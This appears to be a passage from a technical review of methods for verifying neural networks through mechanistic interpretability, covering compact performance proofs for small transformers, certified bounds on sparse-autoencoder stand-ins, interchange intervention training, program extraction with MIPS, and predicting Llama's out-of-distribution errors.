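On heavily corrupted images of coloured digits, the robust method had an error of 215, compared with 471 for the best earlier method and 22,201 for a version without the protection. On battery-manufacturing data, its improvement over the unprotected version was much smaller than the spread of the results. On clean data from linear systems, the unprotected version was slightly better.

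This bound is closer to what a verifier needs because it covers unobserved environments. But it averages over interventions, so the error could still be large for a rare one. The user must also know both causal graphs and which interventions in one correspond to which in the other. The theory assumes that each variable has its own independent source of randomness, which fits a factory better than a neural network, where the input determines every activation.

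*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* describes a warehouse robot whose learned model rates a rarely used shortcut as safe because the robot has never encountered a forklift there. It proposes that the verifier mark such routes as uncertified and update the error estimates as data arrive. It notes that current estimates are conservative and often assume that the data stay the same.

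### From a mechanism to a proof

For a small enough network, researchers can prove a bound from the weights instead of estimating it from samples. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) did this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* for transformers that read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. They trained 151 networks from different random starting points, and the networks' average accuracy was 99.92 per cent.

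Each network has a single attention head, which attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4, so if the two largest numbers are 51 and 50, about 77 per cent of the attention goes to 51.

The simplest proof ignores the mechanism and runs the network on all $64^4$ sequences, about 16.8 million. A shorter proof uses the fact that the output mixes contributions from the numbers the head attends to. For the sequence 10, 20, 51, 30, it checks sequences that contain only 51, the final number 30, and at most one of the other two. If the network is right on all of these, it must be right on the original. The shortest proofs avoid checking every combination of three numbers by relying on more of the mechanism and using worst-case bounds for whatever it doesn't explain.

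| Proof | Proven accuracy, average over networks | Approximate number of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Try every sequence | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Use the full mechanism | 70.2% | 2 million |
| The same, without one of the tricks for limiting errors | 34.9% | 2 million |

These are true lower bounds over all sequences, with no confidence level attached. A parasite feature can raise an interchange score, but a wrong explanation can only make a valid proof's bound weaker, not false. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies and found that, among proofs of the same length, the bound was tighter for networks that the explanation fitted better.

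The main obstacle is error with no known structure. Gross and colleagues simplified each of the matrices that determine attention, introducing a small error in each. These errors mostly don't reinforce each other when the matrices are multiplied, but without a known reason for this, a short proof has to allow for the possibility that they do. Two random directions in a 32-dimensional space, the size used in these networks, typically overlap by about 0.18, while the worst case is 1. This difference grows over several matrices, so the proven limit on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the bound on accuracy worthless.

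This happened in a network with one layer. Gross and colleagues suspect that larger networks often have no short, readable explanation of why errors don't build up. They suggest settling for heuristic estimates of the typical case, which might be informative but would not be guarantees.

According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), later work obtained useful bounds for networks that do modular addition and other group operations, and more detailed explanations again gave better bounds. People wrote these proofs by hand, and that is the main barrier to proving bounds for larger networks. The paper explores deriving such proofs from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. Proofs could also help to settle disputes between explanations. In *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe two apparently valid but contradictory explanations of the same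 network, and consider compact proofs a promising way to judge explanations.

Proofs about language models have so far covered much less. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove an upper bound on the difference between a layer of a language model and its readable stand-in, such as a sparse autoencoder, when synonyms replace words in a sentence. Training the stand-in for one layer of GPT-2 to be easier to verify cut this bound by about 90 per cent. Even so, only 2 or 3 of its 20 most active features could be proven to stay among the top 20. GPT-2's own instability may be part of the reason, since replacing one word with a synonym changed its next-word prediction in 21 per cent of cases.

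Verifiers can't yet follow a set of inputs through the whole model, so Ladner and Althoff use sample sentences to construct a separate region of activations for each layer. The certificates therefore don't combine into one for the whole model. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) certifies statements about attention, such as which words receive the most attention, for all inputs within a bounded distance of a given input.

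### Training a network to follow a chosen model

Another approach is to choose the high-level model first and train the network to implement it. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) does this with interchange intervention training. The researcher decides in advance which part of the network will hold each variable. Suppose the network should add three numbers by first computing $X + Y$. Training copies the values of the neurons chosen to hold $X + Y$ from a run on (7, 4, 5) into a run on (1, 2, 3), then changes the weights to bring the output closer to $(7 + 4) + 3 = 14$.

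*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025) uses the method for patients with type 1 diabetes. It states that if the interchange loss reaches zero, the chosen model is guaranteed to be a causal abstraction of the network. The guarantee requires zero loss on every possible pair of inputs, but training measures the loss on only some pairs. For the rest, the researcher must still rely on a statistical bound obtained by testing new pairs.

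The method still removes the need to search through hundreds of alignments, which makes passing the test by chance less likely, and it has no learned alignment map that could perform the computation in the network's place. But someone must already have the high-level model, which extraction was supposed to provide. If they choose a model in which lamps cause collisions, training will build that mistake into the network. The method seems most useful when people know part of the answer. For example, a network could learn freely how to judge distance from camera images, while training forces its braking to follow a written rule.

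*CAuSE* (Bandyopadhyay, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2025) leaves the original classifier unchanged and uses interchange interventions to train a second network that explains it in words. The paper's proof that the second network is a causal abstraction assumes that training fully succeeds. The proof is also for a system that includes a copy of the classifier's final layers, but the method drops that copy when it writes explanations for users.

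### Replacing the network with code

If someone extracts a program from a network and runs the program instead, the program has to be correct, but it doesn't have to match the network on every input. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, automated the extraction for small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and update an internal state.

Their system, MIPS, first finds the smallest network that does the task perfectly. It then groups the network's internal states into clusters, labels the clusters with bits or whole numbers, and looks for the simplest formulas that reproduce the changes from one state to the next. In a network that adds binary numbers, the states formed four clusters, one for each combination of the current output bit and the carry bit. In the extracted program, the output bit is 1 if an odd number of the two input bits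 and the previous carry are 1, and the new carry is 1 if at least two of those three bits are 1.

To add 3 and 1, or 11 and 01 in binary, the program starts from the right. The digits 1 and 1 give 0 and carry 1. Next, 1, 0 and the carry give 0 and carry 1. The final carry becomes the leading 1, so the answer is 100, which is 4. Michaud and colleagues used Dafny, a tool for checking proofs about programs, to show that this program correctly adds any two binary numbers. Interchange interventions could not have established the same for the network, no matter how many were run.

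MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's latest model at the time, solved 30 from examples, and MIPS solved 13 that it didn't. Networks had learned all 62 tasks perfectly, so MIPS's failures came from extraction, not training. Some extractions failed because noise put a few wrong entries in the table of state changes, so no simple formula fit. Others failed because the network stored continuous quantities instead of separate states, for example when counting which number had appeared most often.

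Three of the solved tasks were small world models that predict motion under Newton's laws with no force, with gravity and with a spring. MIPS failed on a fourth, with a magnetic field. The three successes are encouraging, but physicists already knew the laws. The Dafny proof was possible because addition has a mathematical definition, whereas a program that predicts pedestrians has none and can only be checked by observation. Michaud and colleagues wrote the addition proof by hand and left extending MIPS to transformers and much larger networks for future work.

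### Predicting errors on unfamiliar inputs

A tested abstraction can be useful without a guarantee if it helps detect when the network is likely to be wrong. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, mainly on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using high-level models that earlier studies had tested.

In the task of naming who receives a gift, the variable is whether the repeated name came first or second. The researchers copy the value in this variable's subspace from a new sentence into several sentences that Llama is known to answer correctly. If Llama computed the position correctly in the new sentence, the copied value should make it give the predicted names in the other sentences. The more often it does, the more likely Llama's answer to the new sentence is to be right.

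Huang and colleagues measured how often a randomly drawn correct answer scored higher than a randomly drawn incorrect one. Guessing gives 50 per cent. When they changed the language of the names, the method reached 99.7 per cent, compared with 77 for Llama's own confidence, the best of the methods that don't use the causal variable. When they changed the currency in the price task to Turkish lira, it reached 86 per cent, compared with 63 for confidence. The method was best in 8 of 10 such tests. Its advantage was small on multiple-choice exam questions, where the high-level model described little more than the format.

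In the lira test, Llama's accuracy fell from 96 to 91 per cent, so about 90 of every 1,000 answers were wrong. Suppose a warning system catches 80 per cent of errors and wrongly flags 20 per cent of correct answers. Out of 1,000 answers, it would flag 254 and accept 746, and 18 of the accepted answers would be wrong. The error rate among accepted answers would fall from 9 to 2.4 per cent. This would help an operator who can send flagged questions to a person, but it would be hard to base a safety proof on it, because the rates could change with other kinds of unfamiliar input and all of these tests changed details that should not have affected the answer.

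Higher interchange intervention accuracy generally went with better error prediction on familiar inputs, except when the accuracy was close to 100 per cent. Some early layers had very high interchange accuracy but predicted errors poorly. Huang and colleagues think this is because Llama computes the values in those layers easily, whether or not its final answer is right.
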